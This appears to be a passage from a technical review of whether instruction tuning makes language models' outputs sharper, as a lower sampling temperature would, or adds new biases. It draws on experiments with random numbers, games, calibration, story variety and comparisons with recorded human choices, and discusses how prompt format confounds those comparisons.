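People also avoid repeats when they try to produce a random sequence. Unlike the preference for 7, this tendency was almost absent in the base model, and cooling would probably have increased repeats. For example, the invented model that gives 7 a probability of 0.15 at every position produces sequences with 3.3 repeats on average at T = 1. At T = 0.25, 7 comes up about half the time and the average rises to 4.9. Cooling could reduce repeats only if the base model had a slight tendency to avoid reusing numbers and this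 outweighed its preference for particular numbers. Avoidance of repeats is therefore the best candidate in these experiments for something that tuning added.

It also made the overall counts more even among the 70-billion-parameter models, where the three Tülu versions had chi-square values of 18.3 to 22.9 across the eleven integers, against 29.2 for the base model. A model that never repeats itself spreads its answers evenly within each sequence, but its next answer is also easier to predict, so the more even totals don't show that tuning made these models more random.

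The games tested predictability directly. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent program read the model's probabilities before each round and played the move that beats the model's most likely choice. In hide-and-seek, the program searched the one of seven hiding places that the model was most likely to choose. Each score in the table is the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 in the first game and 71.4 in the second.

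| 70-billion-parameter model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Tuning made the models much easier to beat. In hide-and-seek, the base model lost 24.5% of its rounds and the full Tülu model lost 66.8%. But the opponent exploits whichever move is most likely, so the scores depend on how predictable a model is and hardly at all on what it prefers. Lowering the base model's temperature would lower its scores too. If the base model always had one favourite hiding place and used the other six equally often, a temperature of about 0.27 would raise its losses to the tuned model's level. Most of the table is therefore compatible with sharpening alone.

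One rock-paper-scissors result fits the sharpening explanation less well. The tuned models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do. The base models were slightly less predictable after a tie than after a loss, and about as predictable after a win as after a loss. A lower temperature would normally exaggerate such a pattern, not reverse it. But the averages combine many different game situations, so the reversal is only suggestive.

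West and Potts asked three of the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday topics, and people compared the results in pairs. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but never the one judged most pleasant. Raters tended to prefer the more pleasant poems (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but not the more original ones (−0.08). This fits the theory that raters reward familiar text, although four topics and five poems per model is a small sample. The printed examples also show the loss of variety. All five of the Meta model's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly", and its five poems about coffee have only two different opening lines.

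### Matching entropy by heating the tuned model

West and Potts tested whether a base model is better at producing random numbers simply because its output has more entropy. They ran the 8-billion-parameter tuned models at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, and for each model took the lowest temperature at which the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's. At those temperatures, the tuned models' valid integers were still further from uniform than the base model's, even though many of the tuned models had considerably more entropy.

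West and Potts measured entropy over the whole vocabulary but uniformity over only the eleven integers, so a model can gain all the entropy it needs from tokens outside the comparison. They suggest that this happened, and that the higher temperature moved probability to tokens that aren't valid answers instead of evening out the integers. If so, the entropy match is much weaker than it seems, and the failure to restore the base model's distribution is less evidence against sharpening than it seems.

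An example with invented numbers shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a tuned model gives 7 a probability of 0.70 and each of the other ten integers 0.0299, with the remaining 0.001 spread over 100,000 tokens that aren't valid answers. The base model always answers with an integer, giving 7 a probability of 0.15 and the others 0.085 each, so its entropy is 3.4 bits. The tuned model's entropy starts at 1.9 bits. At T = 1.5 it reaches 6.4 bits, well past the 3.4-bit target, and the procedure stops. But more than half of those bits come from invalid tokens, which now have 21% of the probability. Among the valid answers, entropy is only 2.8 bits and 7 still has 45% of the probability.

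The experimenter would conclude that entropy does not explain the preference for 7, even though tuning in this example only sharpened the choice between integers. Dropping the invalid tokens first and then sampling from the eleven integers alone at about T = 5.6 would recover the base model's distribution exactly. The published procedure can therefore reject sharpening even when it is the complete explanation. The real models might also fail a better test, but their failure in this one is weak evidence against sharpening.

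Other work confirms that raising the temperature shifts probability to invalid outputs. Banayeeanzade and colleagues calculated the probability of every valid sequence of random digits for OLMo 3 7B Instruct. As they raised the temperature, rare valid sequences became more likely, but invalid sequences gained much more probability, and this effect grew with sequence length. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models, some of them instruction-tuned, at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5.0. The Llama 3.2 models and GPT-OSS-20B already produced fewer valid answers at T = 1.5.

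Banayeeanzade and colleagues also tested something close to the remedy. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name a random US state and, at each step, sampled only from the top k tokens, where k was the number of valid tokens. At some temperature, the answers were then all valid and fully varied. This worked because the tuned model still ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones, so the restriction removed only invalid tokens and raising the temperature could even out the probabilities of the rest. The restriction worked less well for random digits because some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

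West and Potts did not cool the base model, but doing so would avoid most of this trouble, because a lower temperature takes probability away from the long tail of unlikely tokens. Cooling could still make valid answers rarer if the base model's most likely next token were a line break or the start of another question. Whether the temperature is raised or lowered, matching the entropy of the answer distribution alone is safest.

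### Drawing from a stated distribution

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested both uniform and uneven random choices. They told models which distribution to draw from, such as A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, then asked for a single draw 200 times. The five targets were a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options.

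With tuning, the average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models also did poorly, each missing both of the uneven five-option targets by more than 0.20, so tuning worsened an existing weakness.

Distance from a target is also an imperfect measure of sharpening, because sharpening can move a model closer to an uneven target before moving it past. On the 70/30 choice, the tuned Llama model's distance from the target was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model. If the base model picked A 55% of the time, cooling it to about T = 0.24 would bring it to 70%. Jang and colleagues did not compare the two models' log odds option by option, which would have shown whether tuning kept the order of the answers.

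Their work is more informative about when the change happens. In the copies of OLMo 2 saved after each training stage, the average distance rose every time:

| OLMo 2 7B after | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| SFT | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

SFT accounts for about 41% of the total rise, DPO for 44% and the final stage for 15%. These shares might differ if the stages came in another order, because each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. Still, a large part of the rise occurred before any preference data was used. Mistral's distance also more than doubled after tuning, although its developers describe only SFT and no training on human preferences. Raters alone therefore can't explain these results.

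More training alone does not cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder is the Qwen2.5 base model after further pretraining on trillions of tokens without instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version of the same model reached 0.540.

Jang and colleagues then varied the amount of tuning continuously. They subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a factor α, and added the result to the base model's weights. Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned one, and α = 1.25 gives a model pushed beyond its actual tuning. They used the same prompt throughout, which removes the difference in format that complicates most comparisons.

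| α | OLMo 2, base to SFT | Qwen2.5, base to Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.459 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.519 |

The average probability of the most likely answer also rose, from 0.40 to 0.55 for OLMo 2 and from 0.59 to 0.95 for Qwen2.5. So the tuning update itself makes the answers more concentrated, apart from any effect of the prompt format. An experimenter could use the same series of models to test whether a larger α sharpens the answers as a lower temperature would. If it does, the log odds between any two answers should grow by the same factor on every question as α rises.

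The most extreme figure comes from GPT-4o, a tuned model. On the 70/30 choice, the natural log odds between its two answers were between 14 and 15, whereas a 70/30 split needs log odds of 0.85. Reducing them to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. At T = 2 the model would still choose B less than once in a thousand draws. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's base version, so nobody can say how much of this gap tuning created, or whether tuning preserved the order of the answers.

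Asking GPT-4o for a 70/30 split made it more certain of A, although the log odds in favour of A were already 6.5 without any stated distribution. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages, the model switched from always answering A to always answering B, as though the percentages identified the correct answer. When they asked for 20 draws in a single reply, or for the probabilities themselves, its average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03.

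If tuned models in general treat a request for one random draw as a question with a best answer, then a change in how they interpret the task explains their answers, rather than a transferred bias or simple sharpening. Similarly, when given a lottery question, a base model might continue the text as one of many possible people would, while a tuned model might give what looks like the best answer every time.

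Later and larger models still have this problem. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gave tuned models 448 sampling tasks. A model passed a task if a statistical test could not distinguish 100 of its answers from the true distribution. Every model passed fewer than 40% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, while the far smaller Qwen 3.5 2B passed 18%.

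### Repairing calibration with one temperature

The most encouraging result for the temperature explanation concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but that versions tuned with RLHF were not. Raising the tuned models' temperature to 2.5 on every test largely fixed their calibration.

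Raising the temperature worked much better here than it did for random integers. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question has a short list of allowed answers, so probability can spread to only a few others. Another is that calibration is an easier standard to meet, because it compares only averages over many questions. Suppose two models answer a set of two-option questions and each gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.60. Both are calibrated if each is right on 60% of the questions, but they could prefer different answers on as many as 80% of them. Restoring calibration this way therefore shows that tuning inflated confidence by a fairly constant factor, but tuning may also have changed which answers the model prefers.

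Kadavath and colleagues also report that Bai and colleagues, in earlier work at Anthropic, found gender-bias scores for RLHF models that were very close to those of the base language model at a lower temperature. Pure sharpening predicts this result, which is the nearest thing to a positive result for the temperature-matched comparison on any kind of bias. How much it supports sharpening depends on how the temperature was set. If the researchers looked for a temperature at which the bias scores agreed, the agreement is partly built in. Gender associations in text also differ from errors of judgment, so the result is a precedent for the comparison but limited evidence about cognitive biases.

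Later studies make a universal correction look unlikely. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) observe that RLHF disturbs calibration by varying amounts. Their method, which predicts a separate temperature for every token, improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. It is far too flexible to serve as a bias control, but the improvement suggests that tuning sharpens some predictions more than others.

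The best single temperature also varies by model and task. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) needed T = 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B on two-option geography questions. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which uses yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, raising the temperature helped a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model but made less difference to Qwen2.5 72B. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning stated its confidence in words on medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which compressed stated confidences of 50–100% into 50–62% and so removed most of the information in them. An experimenter therefore can't simply take 2.5 from the literature for a bias test.

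*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models tuned with RLHF favoured confident phrases over hesitant ones even at the maximum temperature. An open reward model, trained to predict human ratings, gave confident phrases an average score of 0.82 and hesitant ones −1.86, so the preference could plausibly have come from human raters. That it persisted at the maximum temperature does not support this explanation, because a preference learned in pretraining would have persisted too. Only testing the base model on the same phrases could distinguish the two explanations.

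### Variety of ideas

Tuned models also lose variety in what they write about. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had base and tuned models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A second model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other features, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels. They used Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Story variety increased with size in base models but generally decreased in tuned ones, so the gap widened. The paper cites an earlier report by Murthy, Ullman and Hu that alignment reduces the range of concepts a model covers.

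These measurements were made without matching the two models' temperatures, which would be hard to do for stories. But Springer and colleagues tested their explanation for the lost variety in another way. They argue that SFT data covers a narrower range of subjects than pretraining data, and that the model learns this narrowness along with the style of the answers. In their experiments, models that fitted the SFT data more closely produced less varied stories, as did models trained on more SFT examples. They then labelled documents by subject during pretraining and, during SFT, trained the model on the answers but not on the labels. A 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way recovered about 85% of the variety that ordinary SFT had lost. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't require a model to narrow its range of subjects as much as ordinary SFT does.

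*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* seems to contradict this, because more SFT data brought its models' variety closer to that of people. The results differ because those models trained on varied data, with answers from thousands of survey respondents and programs by many authors. In both studies, SFT moved the models towards the spread of whatever they trained on. Small datasets could still reduce variety. Qwen 3.5 2B was about as varied as American survey respondents before fine-tuning. After training on small samples of their answers, two of its answers to the same question matched up to 2.2 times as often as two people's did, and it returned to the human level only with more data.

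The same paper contains the clearest cases of models that are too varied. Four instruction-tuned models each wrote 32 programs for every problem in a large collection, and the researchers compared the structure of the programs. The two Qwen models' programs were more varied than programs written by people, while the two Gemma models' programs were less varied. Errors may account for some of the Qwen models' extra variety, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to parse as Python, and incorrect programs can differ in more ways than correct ones.

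All four models had already been instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show that tuning made any of them more varied than its base model. Even so, a bias test should allow the base model's fitted temperature to exceed 1. If it does, matching makes the base model's outputs more random, which usually moves its bias score towards zero, and sharpening can't explain a higher score in the tuned model.

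## Comparisons with recorded human choices

There is no known correct rate at which a model should choose a certain $3,000, as there is for how often a random number generator should produce 7. Suppose a base model scores 0.10 on the certainty effect and its tuned version scores 0.38. These scores alone don't show whether tuning made the model more like people. If people score 0.40 on the same questions, the tuned model is closer to them, but if they score 0.15, the base model is closer. Under rater-bias transfer, a model picks up its raters' errors, so tuning should move it towards the choices people make. A move away from those choices counts against transfer, but a move towards them doesn't prove it, because sharpening can have the same effect.

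### Predicting decisions in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people made in four kinds of multi-round game. In the bargaining games, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that usually loses value each round. In persuasion, a buyer decides 20 times whether to trust a seller who profits from every sale. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can leave to trade with someone else. The matrix games, which people played for ten rounds each, are the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

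For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history so far, then read its answer probabilities directly, without sampling. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the model's probability of accepting (or buying, or cooperating) and the person's choice, coded as 1 or 0. They counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor. They also tested the models on one-shot matrix games and on choices between two lotteries, for which they used the share of people who chose each option.

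| Setting | Human data | Base model ahead | Tuned model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 2,416 games, about 93,000 decisions | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 1,001 problems, 28–31 people each | 28 | 62 |

Base models matched recorded human choices better than tuned models did in the multi-round games, by 213 comparisons to 22, but tuned models did better in both simpler settings. Tuned models also did better in the first round of the multi-round games, before there was any history. They led 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though only the bargaining result was statistically significant. From the second round on, base models led 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to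 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to a normative bias. On their account, tuned models predict behaviour people approve of, which works for simple choices but fails once players bluff, retaliate and build reputations.

The comparisons in the study aren't independent, but its p-values, some below 10⁻⁴⁰, were calculated as if they were. Every pair is tested against the same human decisions, and 32 of the 120 pairs are Qwen models. Some pairs also differ by more than tuning. At each of three sizes, two different Code Llama base models are paired with the same tuned model, which can't have come directly from both. Most of the tuned models had both SFT and preference tuning, so the results can't show which stage caused the change.

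### Format checks and filters

In the main comparison, base models received plain text and tuned models received their chat template. Base models still led on the multi-round games when both were given the same format, by 5.0 to 1 with plain text and 5.3 to 1 with the chat template. The difference in format may therefore have inflated the main ratio of 9.7 to 1, but it didn't create the lead.

Shapira and colleagues also tried other wordings for bargaining and negotiation. Across the ten that gave usable results, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. One wording told the models to predict what a participant had decided, and base models won 105 to 3. This makes it less likely that the tuned models lost only because they were making their own choices instead of predicting the participant's. All ten wordings ended with the start of a structured record for the model to complete. With looser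 endings such as "Answer:", the share of base model answers that were valid fell from about 90% to below 10%.

The main results exclude a pair from a game if either model assigned less than 80% of its probability, on average, to valid answers. This is sensible because several tuned Gemma models assigned 1% or less to valid answers in the persuasion game, and rescaling would have made that tiny share look like a confident prediction.

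A second filter is more questionable because it selects pairs by the outcome of the test. It excludes a pair if both models' correlations with human decisions were below 0.3. In persuasion, it removed 3 wins for base models and 13 for tuned ones. Without this filter, base models lead 284 to 50 overall, and without either filter they lead 380 to 100. Base models lead with or without the filters, but the size of their lead depends heavily on which pairs are included.

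### What a Pearson correlation can hide

Differences in how concentrated the models' answers are could account for some of the lead. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning lowered the entropy of multiple-choice answers on every benchmark tested. On one set of questions, Llama's accuracy stayed at 82.2% while its answers became more concentrated.

A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and lowering the temperature can make a linear relationship curved. Suppose 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of people accept four offers, and a base model at T = 1 gives acceptance probabilities of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The correlation is 1. At T = 0.2, the model's probabilities become 0.88, 0.99, 0.999 and almost exactly 1, and the correlation falls to 0.83. A tuned model that differed from its base only in having sharper probabilities would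 therefore correlate less well with the human choices, even though it ranks the offers in the same order.

A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, depends only on the order of the values. When each question has two options, applying a single temperature to all the questions transforms every probability by the same increasing function. This preserves their order, so the rank correlation with human choices stays the same, as long as the software stores the probabilities precisely enough to avoid ties. If a tuned model and its base had different rank correlations, sharpening alone could not explain the difference.

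In negotiation, changing the temperature can reverse which of two decisions has the higher probability of accepting, because there are three options rather than two. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives accepting, rejecting and leaving probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in one decision, and 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 in another. At T = 0.5, the probability of accepting is 0.49 in the first and 0.51 in the second.

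Rank correlation can also miss an effect of tuning. If tuning made a model more willing to accept every offer by adding a constant to its log odds, the order would again stay the same. The experimenter could help address this by raising the tuned model's temperature until it matched the base model as closely as possible, then recalculating both correlations with human choices. The log-odds test would show any general shift towards accepting. Shapira and colleagues report only Pearson correlations, including in their appendices, but they could calculate both measures from the probabilities they have already extracted.

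Their tables contain some changes that sharpening is unlikely to produce. In bargaining, Llama 3 70B's correlation with human decisions was 0.35 before tuning and −0.36 after. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.39 to −0.27, and Mistral Small 24B from 0.32 to −0.31. A negative correlation means the tuned model gave acceptance a higher average probability for offers people rejected than for offers they accepted.

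Cooling can reverse a Pearson correlation, but only if the base model is narrowly wrong about many offers and nearly certain about others. Suppose people accept half of the offers. The base model gives acceptance a probability of 0.45 for half of the accepted offers, 0.99 for the other half, and 0.55 for every rejected offer. The correlation between these probabilities and people's choices is 0.41, and it falls to −0.56 at T = 0.05. The rank correlation is zero at both temperatures. This pattern is unusual, and it would be surprising if it explained the reversals in large models from different developers, so tuning probably changed which offers these models expect people to accept.

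### What the reversal between settings adds

Tuned models match human choices less closely than base models do in long games, but more closely on lotteries. Shapira and colleagues point out that a simple loss of ability can't explain this reversal. It doesn't rule out sharpening, though, because lowering the temperature can raise or lower a Pearson correlation.

Temperature also affects the evidence from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Across the one-shot games, the correlation with equilibrium predictions was 0.62 for people's choices and averaged 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models. In many such games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is to pick one option every time, so the predicted probability of choosing a given option is 0 or 1. Suppose the predictions for four games are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a base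 model's probabilities are 0.20, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.80. Their correlation with the equilibrium predictions is 0.81. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.2 raises it to 0.94 without teaching the model anything about equilibrium play.

The one-shot result also seems to conflict with the appendix table of results for each pair, where no model's correlation with human choices in these games is above 0.16. With those correlations, the 0.3 filter would have excluded every pair, yet the main text counts 71 pairs after filtering. The table may use a different calculation, but the 57 to 14 result deserves little weight until someone explains the discrepancy.

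The lottery results are more informative. In many of the pairs where tuning improved the match with people's choices, the base model had hardly tracked them. Llama 3.1 8B's correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.67 with tuning, and Yi 1.5 34B's from 0.13 to 0.74. Nearly all base models with correlations of 0.70 or more stayed ahead of their tuned versions, usually by a small margin. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, went from 0.77 to 0.74. The large gains plausibly come from better understanding of the task, and the small losses could easily come from sharpening, so neither has to reflect a new preference.

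The contrast between first and later rounds is better evidence of changed content, because the games and the measure stay the same. But it doesn't show whether a tuned model falls behind because it expects people to be too cooperative or because it uses a long history poorly. The base models' advantage also grew with size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. This makes weak reading a less likely explanation for the tuned models' losses, but larger tuned models may also be sharper, as West and Potts found with random integers.

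### Where people agree and where they don't

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of lower entropy from the other effects of tuning. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including responses to moral dilemmas and choices between gambles, and scored models on how closely they predicted the distribution of people's answers. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than giving every option the same probability. In 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, and lowered them where people were most divided.

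Sharpening alone would produce this pattern. Suppose a base model gives the most popular answer a probability of 0.70 on two questions. Lowering its temperature to T = 0.5 raises both probabilities to 0.84. If 90% of people chose that answer on the first question, the model's error falls from 0.20 to 0.06. If only 60% chose it on the second, the error rises from 0.10 to 0.24.

Hu and colleagues used a mediation analysis to divide the effect of tuning into a part that works through lower entropy and a remainder. Lower entropy accounted for a loss of 1.74 points and the remainder for a gain of 6.46. They suggest that the gain came from better instruction following.

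However, they read the base models' token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B. When they read token probabilities from tuned models instead, every model they tried did much worse, and many scored far below zero. Some of the 6.46 points may therefore come from this difference in method. They also calculated entropy from the stated percentages, which a temperature setting doesn't directly change.

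The tuned versions of OLMo 2 allow a cleaner comparison, because all of them output percentages. Between SFT and DPO, the score rose from −20.5 to 9.4 for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 11.3 to 19.8 for the 32-billion-parameter model, but fell from −11.4 to −19.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model. These averages cover all the datasets, including opinion surveys, so they provide little evidence about any single bias, but they suggest that preference tuning does not consistently move a model towards or away from people.

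Human data combine the answers of many people, while researchers often give a model one fixed prompt. Jang and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for an occupation 200 times. The entropy of its answers was about 1.1 bits with a fixed prompt and about 2.8 bits with ten paraphrases of the question. A temperature fitted on one wording may therefore overstate how much less a tuned model's answers vary than those of a human population.

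### Survey questions and moral dilemmas

Researchers can also compare models with known trends in human behaviour instead of with people's recorded answers to the same questions. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* does this for survey response biases in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 models. The researchers drew 50 answers per question at T = 1, so sharpening could affect the results.

People are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden. One test for this effect takes the percentage of "no" answers when a model is asked whether something should be allowed, minus the percentage of "yes" answers when it is asked whether the same thing should be forbidden. A model that behaves like people should have a positive score. The three Llama 2 base models scored −60, −55 and −42, while their chat versions scored −7, −7 and 4, none significantly different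 from zero.

The base scores may have little to do with forbidding. "Yes" was option A, and a model that answers A 80% of the time regardless of the question would score 20 − 80 = −60. Lowering that model's temperature to 0.5 would move its score to −88. Tuning instead brought the actual scores close to zero, so it must have done more than sharpen the answers.

Another test had the opposite result, in that tuning appeared to add a human-like bias. When a five-point scale loses its middle option, people tend to move to the mild options on either side. The shift was 1, −3 and 12 percentage points in the base models and 20, 21 and 26 in the chat models. Sharpening could be partly responsible for the difference. If a model gives the five options probabilities of 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10 at T = 1, removing the middle one raises the total for the mild options from 50% to 71%. At T = 0.5,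 the same change raises it from 53% to 86%, so the shift grows from 21 points to 33.

The chat models also reacted more strongly to typos and scrambled letters, which earlier research found do not affect people's answers. In 23 of the 29 cases where both versions of a model reacted significantly, the chat version reacted more strongly. Sharpening might explain this result too, because it can magnify small shifts in probability.

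Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments, the first with 285 participants and four tuned models. The models favoured inaction more than people did. They also tended to answer "no" even when the researchers reworded a question so that "no" meant the opposite course of action, a bias that people did not show.

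The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version had both biases, but the base version and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not. Further training therefore doesn't always produce these biases. The simplest form of rater-bias transfer also doesn't easily explain the preference for "no", because people didn't have it when they answered the dilemmas themselves. Raters might still have rewarded cautious answers, which could have taught a model to say "no".

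Sharpening also remains a possible explanation, because lowering the temperature can turn a leaning towards "no" that is too slight to notice into a strong one. Running the base version of Llama 3.1 on the same dilemmas at a lower temperature would show whether it has such a leaning.

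## Prompt format and instruction following as confounds

Lowering a base model's temperature shows which option it favors in a lottery or a moral dilemma only if the model treats the prompt as a question to answer. Base models often don't, so a model can score low on bias without ever comparing the options. Format also affects tuned models, whose answers vary less inside a chat template. Part of the difference that researchers attribute to tuning may therefore come from the prompt.

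### How a misread prompt produces a low score

In the tests by Itzhak and colleagues, base models tended to write more questions instead of answering, and DaVinci nearly always picked the last option, which is enough to give a certainty score of zero. A base model may also put most of its probability on words outside the list of allowed answers. This problem is less visible because rescaling the probability left on the allowed answers still produces a score, though that score may have little to do with what the model would have chosen.

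*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual calculation with a question about whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana. If the letter for "yes" has a probability of 1% and the letter for "no" has 3%, the rescaled probability of "yes" is 25%, even though the valid-answer share is only 4%.

In an invented case with a share of 5%, a base model takes the certainty test, where A is the $3,000 and B is the gamble. After "Answer:", the model may give a letter, state a choice in words or write another question.

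| What the model writes | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| "A" (the $3,000) | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| "B" (the gamble) | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Words choosing the $3,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Words choosing the gamble | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Another question | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Rescaling the probabilities of the two letters to sum to 1 gives the $3,000 a probability of 0.40 in the control and 0.60 in the treatment, for a bias score of 0.20. Including choices written in words gives 0.49 and 0.51, for a score of 0.02. Scoring only the letters could also miss a bias, because the score would be 0 if only the worded choices shifted towards the $3,000.

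*Surface Form Competition* (2021) named the underlying problem: several strings can express the same answer and split its probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change which allowed answer wins if the probability outside the allowed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. This condition can't hold when the allowed answers together receive only 5% of the probability, since 0.95 lies outside them and the gap can't exceed 0.05.

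An 80% share, the minimum average that Shapira and colleagues accepted, isn't always enough. If 0.20 of the probability falls outside the answers to a two-option question, the leading answer needs more than 0.50, leaving less than 0.30 for the other. That is a rescaled probability above 0.625. Their minimum also applies to a model's average over a family of games, so a model could pass with a share of 100% on four-fifths of the decisions and zero on the rest. A bias test should therefore report the share for each item.

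The score can't be interpreted without a high share, but a high share doesn't show that the model understood the question, because a model that always answers with the last letter also has a share of 100%.

### Why cooling does not repair a misunderstanding

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely next token even more likely. In the table above, suppose another question always starts with a line break, which has probability 0.55, and a worded choice always starts with "The", which has probability 0.40. Lowering the temperature to T = 0.5 over the whole vocabulary shrinks the share of the two letters from 5% to about 0.3%, but the score calculated from the letters alone rises from 0.20 to 0.38. An experimenter who looked only at that score would see the bias grow, even though the model now rarely answers with a letter.

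The first few tokens of an answer can affect accuracy much more than the sampling temperature does. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. When Olmo-3-7B's answers began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version trained by reinforcement learning reached 75%. The prompt contained no added instruction or worked example, so the base model could already solve many of these problems but usually began its answers in a way that didn't lead to a solution.

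Lowering the temperature would probably not have produced this opening, because the full stop and blank line ranked second on average among possible first tokens.

Lowering the temperature does help when a model can already do the task but sometimes makes errors. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on science and mathematics questions, with five worked examples in the prompt. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised the base model's accuracy from 63.5% to 74.0% and the tuned model's from 75.9% to 77.6%, which shrank the gap from 12.4 percentage points to 3.6. With examples in the prompt, much of the base model's disadvantage at T = 1 apparently came from random sampling.

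### Changing the template and keeping the model

The clearest evidence that format affects variety comes from experiments that change the format but keep the model the same. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) gave five tuned models the same tasks, once with the full chat template and once as a bare instruction, and sampled answers at T = 1. For stories, it measured the average distance in meaning between answers to the same prompt, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing. The table averages its three story tasks.

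| Tuned model | Chat template | Plain instruction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.24 | 0.39 | 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 0.44 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.22 | 0.39 | 76% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.26 | 0.45 | 73% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.29 | 0.40 | 38% |

Across all nine tasks, the plain instruction produced more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. The Tülu model had only SFT, so the effect doesn't require preference tuning.

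Yun and colleagues then changed parts of the template. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones made the answers only slightly more varied. Even framing the instruction with the ordinary words "user" and "assistant" made the answers less varied than using no framing. Raising the temperature also increased variety less with the template than without it. The temperature needed to undo a tuned model's sharpening therefore depends on the prompt format.

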